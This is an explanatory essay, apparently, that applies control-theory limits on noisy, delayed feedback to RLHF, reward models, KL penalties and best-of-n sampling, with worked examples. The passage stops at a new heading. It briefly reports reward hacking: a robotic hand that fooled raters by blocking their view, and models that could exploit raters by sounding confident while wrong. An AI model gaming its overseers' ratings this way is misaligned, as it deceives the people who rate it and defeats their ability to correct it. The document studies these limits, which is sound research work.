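# Limits on correcting AI model behaviour with noisy human feedback

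## How a model is corrected with human ratings

Developers of AI language models correct them largely by having people rate what the models write. Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and training then shifts the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and is still one stage in training leading models. But raters get tired, and some answers fool them. Training a model harder on imperfect ratings could improve it, or it could copy the raters' mistakes into the model.

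Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, has exact results on how well machines can correct themselves from imperfect measurements. It is much less clear whether those results apply to language models. They would apply only if the process of correcting a model with human ratings has parts that match those of a feedback loop.

### A thermostat and its parts

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a first example. The thermostat switches the heater on whenever the room is colder than 70°F. That temperature is the target, the thermometer is the sensor, and the switching rule is the controller. An open window is a disturbance, something that pushes the room away from the target. The lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) show sensor error as a separate input because it enters the control loop at a different place. An open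 window changes the room's temperature, while a faulty thermometer changes only the reading that the controller acts on.

Suppose a thermostat's thermometer hangs above a lamp and reads two degrees high. The heater shuts off when the reading reaches 70, but the room is then at 68. A more powerful heater does not help. Tighter control holds the room closer to 68, while looser control lets the weather affect the room more and the thermometer's error affect it less. Åström lists this sensitivity to sensor error among the bad properties of feedback, along with instability. In the usual notation, S is the share of a disturbance that remains, T is the share of sensor error that gets in, and S + T = 1.

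The remaining part is delay. If the radiators take twenty minutes to warm the air around the thermometer, the controller keeps heating the room after enough heat is already on the way, and the room overshoots. Heating harder makes the overshoot worse. A system's gain, or correction strength, is how far it moves in response to a given measured error, and the opening question is what happens as that strength increases.

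### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Raters compare its answers two at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such ratings. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the second, but the comparison records only that choice, not whether the reason was the correct name, the length or the careful tone.

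To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. The chance of picking the higher-scored answer rises to 73% when the gap is one and 88% when it is two. The formula therefore allows for some rating error, since raters sometimes pick the worse answer, especially when the scores are close. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the chance depends only on the difference between scores.

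The reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The reward model then scores responses in place of the raters. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and then supplied the scores for training on about 31,000 more. A reward model's score is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that this score is meant to measure, which nobody observes directly.

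In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The most common algorithm in early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Left to itself, this process would drive the model toward whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model gets wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, or reference model:

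maximise: average proxy reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers that the trained model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. A small β makes movement cheap. Liu and colleagues give the exact optimum of this objective, for an answer y to a prompt x:

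new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. A small calculation shows what the formula does. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, and let the reward model score one of them a single point higher. At β = 1 the model ends up giving the favoured answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 it is 88%, and at β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to one. Now suppose that the extra point was a mistake. The formula multiplies it by 1/β all the same, because it has no term that separates merit from error.

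That makes 1/β a natural measure of correction strength in RLHF. In practice, training stops short of the exact optimum, so the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of updates also affect correction strength. Lambert describes practitioners as using up a "KL budget", a total distance from the starting model. Past some distance, a model can overoptimise, meaning that the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it is derived from the same objective and keeps the same β.

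### Other ways to apply the same signal

In repeated, or online, fine-tuning, people rate answers from the updated model, and training continues on the new ratings. Meta's Llama 2 went through five documented rounds of RLHF, and leading models now go through many rounds of training.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model does not change, so each correction applies to only one answer.

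An automatic verifier replaces the raters where a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that must pass tests. The training algorithm uses the verifier's output as it would use a reward model's score. Errors come from the check itself, such as when faulty code passes the tests.

Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the model's weights. A coefficient sets the size of the addition.

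All of these methods use an overseer signal, which is any rating, comparison or automatic score used to correct a model. In each, the target is the behaviour the developers want, and the disturbance is whatever pulls answers away from it, such as habits from web text or a kind of prompt that training never covered. The other parts differ between methods.

| Method | Sensor | Controller | Correction strength | Delay |
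|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Thermometer | Switching rule | Heat per degree of measured error | Time for heat to reach the thermometer |
| RLHF | Raters, by way of the reward model | Training algorithm | KL budget or 1/β; learning rate | Often weeks from rating to update |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Raters, asked again each round | Training algorithm, run again | As in RLHF, for each round | About one round |
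| Best-of-n | Reward model | Choice of the top-scoring answer | n | None per answer, but the reward model ages |
| Training on a verifier | Checking program | Training algorithm | As in RLHF | Time to run the check |
| Steering | Labelled examples behind the vector, or a detector reading the activations | Rule that adds the vector | Steering coefficient | None if preset; otherwise the detector's lag |

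Some of these entries fit better than others. During a single RLHF run with a fixed reward model, the language model gets fast feedback from the reward model, and people correct it only when new ratings arrive. That can take weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. By the time the last batch is in use, the model may no longer write the way it did when people rated it. Steering with a preset coefficient fits even less well, and a control engineer would not call it feedback, because nothing measures the result while the model runs.

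In RLHF, the person in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). People can look at what the last round produced and rate it differently, whereas a thermostat's owner sets the target once and nobody recalibrates the thermometer.

### Two kinds of rating error

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write a rating as a function f of the person, the output, and a random term ε. Mistakes can enter through either f or ε.

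Random rating error is error that, for outputs of the same true quality, does not depend on what the model produced, so it averages out over fresh ratings. It enters through ε. In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. An error rate of about one in five would account for the overall result, because two independent verdicts that each matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The sample is small, and a few people may have changed their minds. Liu and colleagues describe a common model of such raters,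 which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number for each person. When reliability is low, the verdict is close to a coin toss, but the better answer is still more likely to be chosen.

Systematic rating error depends on features of the output, so a model can learn to trigger it, and asking more people does not remove it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters trained a robotic hand to grasp an object but saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. A language model can exploit its raters in much the same way by sounding sure of itself when it is wrong.

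Real ratings do not divide neatly into these two categories. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency, which looks like random error, leaned in a particular direction. They used PRISM and a second collection, PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size would be hard to explain if those raters had merely varied at random around the same verdicts as everyone else.

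### How often raters agree

How often raters agree depends a good deal on the task, so no single figure describes RLHF as a whole. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random choices. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 pairs of model answers.

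Published datasets can show much higher agreement between raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the weighting counts large disagreements more heavily. But the team collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier collection in the same series, with all the ratings kept. The two collections used different rating scales, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

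*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed samples of the disagreements and found that length, style, complexity or an unclear prompt played a part in over 75% of them. Opposite tastes can cancel out in a pooled reward model, but if six raters in ten like long answers and four like short ones, the pooled ratings still favour length, and a model can learn to write long answers. Whether that counts as an error depends on whose idea of quality the model is meant to match.

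Agreement among raters is also a poor guide to accuracy. Raters may disagree because some are careless or because their tastes differ, and they may agree because an answer is good or because it misleads all of them. Everyone watching the robotic hand, for example, could have given it the same high rating.

There are three competing views on what stronger correction does with noisy ratings. One is that the limits from control theory carry over, so a training process strong enough to remove a model's faults must also absorb its raters' errors, and must correct more gently when ratings arrive late. Another is that repeated correction solves the problem, because people who rate the model's new answers can catch what earlier rounds got wrong. The third is that the result depends on the type of rating error, because strong optimisation averages out random mistakes but lets the model exploit systematic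 ones.

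## What control theory proves about disturbance, noise and delay

Control engineers usually study a feedback loop one frequency at a time. Any disturbance, however irregular, is a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. In a linear loop, where doubling an input doubles its effect, each wave passes through without changing the others. Take a single frequency, and let d be the error that would exist without correction, n the sensor error, and e the true error that remains. The controller acts on the reading, e + n. Its correction has size L(e + n), where L, the loop gain, is the change that one unit of measured error produces after passing through the controller and the system. Therefore

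e = d − L(e + n)

and solving for e gives

e = S·d − T·n, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

The sensitivity function S and the complementary sensitivity T are the two shares from the thermostat example. They add up to (1 + L)/(1 + L), which is 1 whatever L is.

With L = 9, feedback removes 90% of a disturbance but lets in 90% of the sensor error. With L = 0.1, it lets in only 9% of the sensor error but also removes only 9% of the disturbance. According to Chen's *Essentials of Control Systems*, rejecting disturbances requires an L much larger than one, while keeping out sensor noise requires an L much smaller than one.

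S and T are complex numbers, because a wave can come back shifted in time as well as larger or smaller. Their sizes can therefore add up to more than one, and both can exceed one at the same frequency. But they cannot both be small, because at every frequency at least one has a size of 0.5 or more (Schuster, 2025, *Performance Limitations*).

Engineers work around this by making L large for slow waves and small for fast ones. This works for a thermostat when the weather changes over hours and the thermometer's reading flickers from second to second. It helps much less when the disturbance and the sensor error change at the same speed.

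### A loop with one setting

The effects are easier to follow in a loop with a single adjustable number, the gain g:

e(t+1) = (1 − g)e(t) + w(t) − g·n(t)

At each step, a disturbance w changes the error e, the sensor reads e plus noise n, and the controller subtracts g times that reading from the error. With g = 0 nothing is corrected, so random disturbances accumulate and the error drifts further from zero. With g = 1 the controller subtracts the whole reading. Above 1 it overcorrects, and at g = 2 each correction reverses the sign of the error without shrinking it, so the loop never settles.

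In this loop L = g/(z − 1), where z = e^(iω) represents a shift of one step for a wave of frequency ω. That gives

S = (z − 1)/(z − 1 + g) and T = g/(z − 1 + g)

A constant offset has z = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1. The loop therefore removes a constant disturbance completely but also copies a constant sensor error in full. The fastest possible wave flips sign at every step and has z = −1. S peaks there at 2/(2 − g), which is 1.33 for g = 0.5 and 4 for g = 1.5. Feedback makes such a disturbance worse because the disturbance has already changed sign by the time each correction takes effect. At g = 1.5 the loop also triples sensor error at this frequency, with T = −3, and S + T is still 4 − 3 = 1.

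### The waterbed effect

In 1945 the engineer Hendrik Bode published a result that ties all the frequencies together. For a loop in continuous time,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · Σ Re(p_k)

The loop must be linear, unchanging over time, and stable with the feedback on. L must be a ratio of two polynomials with at least two more poles than zeros, so that the loop's response falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies ω. Each p_k is an unstable pole, meaning that some part of the system grows as e^(p_k t) when nothing corrects it.

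The logarithm of |S| is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system has no unstable poles, its integral over all frequencies is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies is balanced by an equal amplification, in logarithms, at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it elsewhere.

The condition on L matters because, if L falls off only as 1/ω, the right-hand side has an extra term, −(π/2)·lim sL(s), which can outweigh everything else. For example, L = k/s gives |S| = ω/√(ω² + k²), which is below one at every frequency, so this loop reduces every disturbance. It can do this because it responds continuously and without any lag, which real machines rarely do. Chen notes that in most mechanical systems the response falls off at least as fast as 1/ω and usually faster.

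A loop that works in steps has no such escape. Chen gives the discrete version as

∫₀^π ln|S(e^(iω))| dω = π · (Σ ln|p_k| − ln|1 + γ|)

Here each p_k is the factor by which an unstable part of the system grows per step. γ is the part of the loop's response that takes effect within the same step, so it is zero when a correction acts only on the next step. The number of poles and zeros no longer matters.

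In the one-setting loop, the right-hand side is zero for every stable gain, so the geometric mean of |S| over all frequencies is exactly one. At g = 0.5, the loop reduces disturbances that take longer than about nine steps to repeat and amplifies faster ones by up to a third. Raising g to 1.5 lets the loop reduce disturbances that repeat every five steps, but it then amplifies faster ones by up to a factor of four.

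Instability raises that average. If the error would grow by 10% per step without correction, the average of |S| is 1.1 for any controller of this type that keeps the system stable. The controller therefore has to amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them, but feedback is still worthwhile because the error would grow forever without it.

In *Respect the Unstable*, the text of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never reduce the total. Some theorists had argued that the limit was harmless in practice because a designer could spread the amplification arbitrarily thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies. Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, replied that this requires hardware that responds with great precision over that whole range. Every real system has an "available bandwidth", beyond which nobody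 can predict its response accurately, and the amplification has to fit below it. In discrete time there is no infinite range to use, because no wave is faster than one that flips at every step.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions its pitch error grew like e^(6t) without correction. The airframe and the computers limited accurate control to frequencies below about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3. Zheng (2024), in *Fundamental Limits*, derives the lowest possible peak of S from Bode's integral:

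peak S = e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

With a peak that high, the aircraft could not meet the military's standard safety margin of 45 degrees of phase, and Stein's version of the design achieved 35 at best. Several teams had used advanced design software to search for a better controller before accepting that none existed. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

Bode's integral assumes that corrections can be as large and as fast as the controller demands. In the same lecture, Stein also warns that when they cannot, an unstable system is safe only for small errors. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached their limits. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor was unstable at low power and the operators had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. When the power surged, the controller drove in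 all three available banks of control rods at full speed, but Stein judges that the correction was too small and too slow.

### The best gain when errors are random

S + T = 1 and Bode's integral are conservation laws. They hold at every gain that keeps the loop stable, so they cannot determine which gain is best. Determining that also requires specifying how large the disturbances and sensor errors are.

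Let w and n be independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviations σw and σn. After the loop has run for a while, the variance V of the true error stops changing. Squaring the equation of the loop and averaging then gives

V = (1 − g)²V + σw² + g²σn²

and therefore

V = (σw² + g²σn²) / (g(2 − g))

Suppose the standard deviation of the sensor noise is ten times that of the disturbance, with σn = 1 and σw = 0.1. The table shows how much of the variance comes from each source.

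| Gain g | From disturbances | From sensor error | Total variance | Peak of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 1.005 |
| 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.013 | 3.000 | 3.01 | 4 |

At g = 0.01 the loop barely responds to its sensor, so disturbances accumulate. At g = 1 each sensor error is copied in full. The best gain is about 0.095, where the standard deviation of the true error is 0.32, a third of the sensor error's standard deviation. The loop can be more accurate than its sensor because each correction is small, so the errors in successive readings partly cancel. Above g = 1, increasing the gain raises both the variance due to disturbances and the variance due to sensor error.

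A gain that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises the variance from 0.105 to about 0.13, so the choice does not have to be precise. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the condition for the optimum, with q = σw²/σn²:

g² + qg − q = 0

When the sensor is much noisier than the disturbance, the best gain is close to σw/σn, so the controller should correct more strongly when its readings are less noisy. If it could average ten independent readings at each step, the best gain would rise to 0.27 and the variance would fall to 0.037.

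This optimum is the steady-state gain of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The filter weighs its own uncertainty against the sensor's:

g = V / (V + σn²)

With V = 0.105 and σn² = 1, that is 0.095 again. If the filter starts with no information about where the system is, its first gain is close to 1, and the gain falls as readings accumulate. Without disturbances, the gain would keep falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which amounts to taking the plain average of all the readings so far, and the variance of the error would shrink toward zero. With disturbances, the gain levels off above zero because old readings describe a system that has since moved.

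The Kalman gain is optimal only if the assumptions about the errors are right. Above all, the sensor's errors must average to zero.

### A sensor that is wrong on average

Now give the sensor a constant bias b, so that it reads e + b plus the random error. Taking averages in the loop, and writing m for the average true error, gives

m(t+1) = (1 − g)m(t) − g·b

The average settles at m = −b for any gain between 0 and 2, which is why a more powerful heater could not make up for the thermometer above the lamp. The average reading is then exactly on target, so the fault doesn't show in the readings.

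Åström calls the general principle behind this the "magic" of integral action. A controller that keeps adding up the measured error can settle only when that error is zero. If the sensor is accurate, the controller removes any constant disturbance, even if the designer does not know its size. The same property makes T equal to one at zero frequency, so a constant sensor error shifts the output by the full size of the error. A designer cannot filter out this sensor error without also filtering out the constant disturbances the loop is meant to remove, because both are at zero frequency.

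What the gain does control is speed. Starting from an average error f, after t steps the loop has

m(t) = (1 − g)^t · f − [1 − (1 − g)^t] · b

The share of the original fault that the loop has removed always equals the share of the bias it has taken on. After ten steps, that share is 10% for g = 0.01, 63% for g = 0.095 and almost 100% for g = 0.5.

Stopping early can therefore leave a smaller error. With f = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 0.095, the average true error reaches zero after about 11 steps, then continues toward −0.5. The average reading is still 0.5 when the true error crosses zero, so someone who trusts the sensor would keep correcting. If the bias has the opposite sign, the average true error falls steadily from 1 toward 0.5 and never reaches zero.

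One assumption deserves attention. Nothing in this loop except the controller pulls the system anywhere. If another force pulls it back toward its uncorrected position with strength k per step, the average error settles at

m = [k/(k + g)]·f − [g/(k + g)]·b

When a constant pull draws the system back toward its original state, the gain affects where the loop settles as well as how fast it gets there. A heater in a house that constantly loses heat behaves this way, and the KL penalty in RLHF is arguably a similar pull. The share of the bias that enters and the share of the original fault that remains still add up to one, so a weaker correction lets in less of the bias but leaves more of the fault by the same share.

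For a biased sensor, the mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. With a bias of b = 0.5, the mean squared error at the Kalman gain is 0.105 + 0.25 = 0.355. Removing all the random error would still leave 0.25, more than two thirds of the total.

### Delay

Suppose that each reading arrives D steps late:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·[e(t−D) + n(t−D)] + w(t)

With a delay of D = 5 steps, a gain of g = 0.5 and no further noise, an error of 1 goes uncorrected for five steps because the controller has no reading of it yet. The controller then subtracts 0.5 at each of the next six steps, because all six readings date from before the first correction. This takes the error from 1 to −2. The error then swings back up to about +4.6, and the oscillation keeps growing. Without the delay, the same gain would halve the error at every step.

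The exact limit comes from finding a wave that the loop sustains without growth or decay. Such a wave changes by 2·sin(ω/2) times its own height per step, and the correction that produces the change is g times its height, so g = 2·sin(ω/2). The delayed correction must also arrive at the right moment to keep the wave going, which first happens at ω = π/(2D + 1). The loop is therefore stable only if

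0 < g < 2·sin(π / (2(2D + 1)))

The upper limit is 2 for D = 0, 1 for D = 1 and 0.28 for D = 5. For long delays it is close to π/(2D + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest correction that keeps the loop stable.

The same limit appears in the training of neural networks. *PipeMare* (2019) describes a way to split a network across processors so that they don't have to wait for each other, but updates are then computed from out-of-date weights. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ and a delay of τ steps, the stability condition is a step size of at most (2/λ)·sin(π/(4τ + 2)). This is the formula above, with g equal to the step size times the curvature. The match is exact because gradient descent on a quadratic loss removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each step, as the one-setting loop does.

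*A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) analyses gradient descent on convex quadratic functions when the gradients are exact but arrive τ rounds late. It finds that correcting at every round is no better than a trivial method that takes one step, then waits τ rounds to observe the result before taking another.

Delay also worsens control well inside the stable range. With D = 5 and the noise levels used earlier, the best gain falls from 0.095 to roughly 0.07, and the variance rises from 0.105 to about 0.16. No controller can get the variance below 0.155, because five more disturbances have occurred since the latest reading, each adding 0.01 to the variance, and the controller has no information about them.

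The stability limit applies to a controller that responds only to the latest reading. A controller that also records its recent corrections can subtract those whose effects have yet to show up in the readings. In this simple loop, that restores stability for every g below 2, but it depends on predicting accurately what each correction will do. Schuster considers an ideal controller for a system with a delay of θ, with no noise and no limit on the controller's actions. Even this controller amplifies disturbances with frequencies above about 1/θ, because its corrections have no effect until θ has passed.

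Delay limits control more severely when the system is also unstable. Åström shows that with an unstable pole p and a delay τ, the peak of S is at least e^(pτ). A person balancing a stick on one hand, for example, has a neural lag of about 0.07 seconds. Shorter sticks fall faster, and with that lag Åström's criterion for robust control rules out sticks shorter than half a metre. Stein reached almost the same length, a foot and a half, from Bode's integral and the available bandwidth of human reactions.

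### Limits that hold for any controller

Bode's integral assumes a linear controller, but a computer can run any rule, including one that ignores small errors or changes its gain as it learns. Information theory shows how much of the limit still holds when the controller isn't linear.

*Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (Martins and Dahleh, 2008) proved a conservation law for the randomness, measured by entropy, that disturbances bring into a loop. Causal feedback, which uses only the past and present, cannot reduce the total because it cannot cancel a random push before it happens. It can only move the randomness to other times or frequencies. For a linear system with a suitably regular Gaussian disturbance, *Information Theoretic Tools for Control* (Gupta and Murray) shows that this law yields Bode's formula as an inequality. The minimum is the same for a nonlinear controller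 as for a simple one.

Advance warning of a disturbance helps a controller counteract it. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) studies a controller that receives a preview of the disturbance over a channel of limited capacity. The preview loosens the limit set by Bode's integral by a constant that measures the rate at which the channel delivers information. For example, a thermostat with a weather forecast can do better than Bode's integral would otherwise allow, but the amount of information in the forecast limits the improvement.

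A separate limit comes from the path between the sensor and the controller. Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, considered a path that carries at most C bits per step. Their result, for a linear system and any causal way of encoding and using the readings, is

total suppression ≤ C − Σ log₂|λ_i|

Total suppression is the average of −log₂|S| over all frequencies, with zero used wherever feedback does not reduce the disturbance. The λ_i are the growth factors of the system's unstable parts. In the one-setting loop nothing grows by itself, so all of C is available for suppression. At g = 0.5, total suppression is about 0.26 bits per step. A yes-or-no signal that is wrong one time in five can carry at most 0.28 bits, so one such signal per step would leave little to spare.

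If C is no greater than Σ log₂|λ_i|, no capacity is left for suppressing disturbances, and the system may not even be stable. The data-rate theorem gives the exact threshold for stability. If the error doubles at every step without correction, the range of possible states doubles too, and one bit of feedback can at best halve it. Some controller can therefore keep the error bounded at any rate above one bit per step, but at one bit or less, any fresh disturbance makes the uncertainty grow without limit. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) reports that the earliest proofs covered systems with a single variable and that later work extended them to several variables, where only the components that grow without correction count toward the threshold.

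More bits than the threshold buy accuracy, with diminishing returns. Gupta and Murray, in *Networked Control with Digital Noiseless Channels*, give a lower bound on the worst error. For a single variable with disturbances no larger than w_max and a rate of r bits above the threshold, it is

worst error ≥ w_max / (1 − 2^(−r))

With a tenth of a bit to spare, the worst error is about 15 times the largest disturbance, w_max. It falls to twice w_max with one spare bit and to about 1.14 times w_max with three. No rate brings it below w_max, because the latest disturbance always arrives before the controller can respond.

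Kostina and Hassibi give the corresponding formula for variance. For the one-setting loop with Gaussian errors, holding the variance at V takes at least

½·log₂(1 + σw²/(V − σw²)) bits per step

Holding the variance at V = 0.105 takes 0.072 bits per step. The noisy sensor supplies exactly that much information at the Kalman gain, so no other processing of its readings could achieve a lower variance. Reaching V = 0.02 would take half a bit per step, and V = 0.011 would take 1.7. The formula shows how better sensing can lower the variance, but it does not replace the calculation of the best gain, because a controller with plenty of information can still overreact to it.

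Most of these results assume that the system under control is linear, even if the controller is not. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, removed that assumption from the relation between information and performance. For a very general class of systems, they defined F as the smallest flow of information from the system's state to the controller's actions that can achieve a given level of performance. The communication rate R that a controller needs over n steps then satisfies

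F ≤ R ≤ F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

When a task requires a lot of information, the gap between the bounds is small relative to that requirement. For the one-setting loop the gap is wide, with a lower bound of 0.07 bits per step and an upper bound of nearly 4. The upper bound proves that a suitable code exists but does not give a practical way to build one. The lower bound holds for any controller, and being nonlinear does not in general exempt a system from needing information.

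## The case that the same limits bind model training

The best argument that control theory's limits carry over to RLHF rests on the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, and does not require a language model to resemble a thermostat. In that formula, 1/β multiplies the whole reward, including any part given by mistake. A developer who lowers β to strengthen the effect of the raters' good judgments therefore also strengthens the effect of their mistakes, whatever the reward model.

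Control theory quantifies the trade-off with S + T = 1 and Bode's integral. The first has an exact counterpart in a simplified version of RLHF, but Bode's integral is much harder to apply to model training. Information theory also limits what a model can learn from ratings, although those limits depend heavily on how raters err.

### A simplified model with an exact trade-off

The following example is an illustration, not a published theorem. Let x measure one behaviour, such as how much an answer hedges, with 0 as the ideal. The base model's answers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean d and variance σ², so d is its average defect. The raters are biased and like answers at b best. The reward model has learned their taste perfectly:

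proxy reward = −(k/2)(x − b)²

Here k sets how steeply the score falls away from the raters' favourite point. Suppose that training can move the mean m of the distribution but not its variance. The KL divergence from the base model is then (m − d)²/(2σ²), and apart from a constant, training maximises

−(k/2)(m − b)² − β(m − d)²/(2σ²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = S·d + T·b, where S = 1/(1 + L), T = L/(1 + L) and L = kσ²/β

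The trained model keeps a share S of the defect and adopts a share T of the bias, where S + T = 1. S and T have the same formulas as in a feedback loop, with kσ²/β as the loop gain. The KL penalty corresponds to the house's heat loss. The bias has a plus sign because b is the point the raters steer toward, whereas a thermometer's bias has a minus sign because a reading that is too high makes the room too cold. If training can also change the variance, the mean is the same and the variance shrinks to S·σ².

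The gain depends on σ² because RLHF works by making some of the base model's answers more common. At the same β, a behaviour that already varies a lot from answer to answer changes more than one that hardly varies.

Now consider two behaviours with the same k and σ². The base model has a defect of 1 in the first, which the raters judge correctly. It has no defect in the second, but there the raters' favourite point is off by b. After training, the squared error of the two means is

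(1 − T)² + b²T²

which is lowest at T = 1/(1 + b²).

| T | L | Error, b = 0.5 | Error, b = 1 | Error, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With b = 0.5, the best setting is T = 0.8, and full correction only raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25. With b = 1, the best setting is T = 0.5, and full correction leaves the model exactly as far from the ideal as it was before training. With b = 2, the best setting is T = 0.2. The first small amount of correction helps in every case, because at T = 0 the error falls at the same rate whatever b is.

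These compromises arise because the same β applies to both behaviours. A developer who knew which behaviour the raters misjudge could leave it alone and fully correct the other, and both errors would be zero. S + T = 1 would still hold for each behaviour separately. Engineers do something similar when they use a large gain for slow waves and a small one for fast waves, but they usually know at which frequencies their sensors are noisy. Developers rarely know which behaviours raters misjudge.

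Unequal variances can also make matters worse. If the standard deviation of answers is twice as large for length as for accuracy, L is four times as large for length. A β that removes half of a fault in accuracy would then give the model 80% of the raters' bias about length.

### How far the example resembles real training

The example assumes a quadratic reward, a Gaussian model, a fixed reward model and training that reaches the exact optimum. Despite the last assumption, the result covers more than one training algorithm, because *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence must end up close to the KL-constrained optimum.

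In practice, some methods gain much less reward than that trade-off allows. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence and compared it with what actual methods achieve. They used a model with about a billion parameters for summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe answers. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every n they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, gained much less reward for the same KL divergence from the base model. The formula for the optimum is therefore a better guide to best-of-n than to a typical PPO run.

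The same paper, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, extends part of the argument beyond Gaussians by comparing a model trained on the true reward with one trained on a proxy. The proxy's error for each answer enters their formula only as e^(error/β). An error that raises every score equally cancels out, but one that favours some answers over others has an effect that they describe as growing exponentially as β falls.

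That exponential describes how strongly training reweights the answers, not how much quality the model loses. In the Gaussian example, the bias adds b²T² to the squared error. This added error levels off at b² because the quadratic proxy still has a definite peak not far from the right one. Rare but very large scoring errors could do much more damage.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models brings the result closer to what the true reward would produce, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires the reward models' errors to average to zero. If all the models learned from raters who prefer b, their average also scores b higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

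### How much a label can carry

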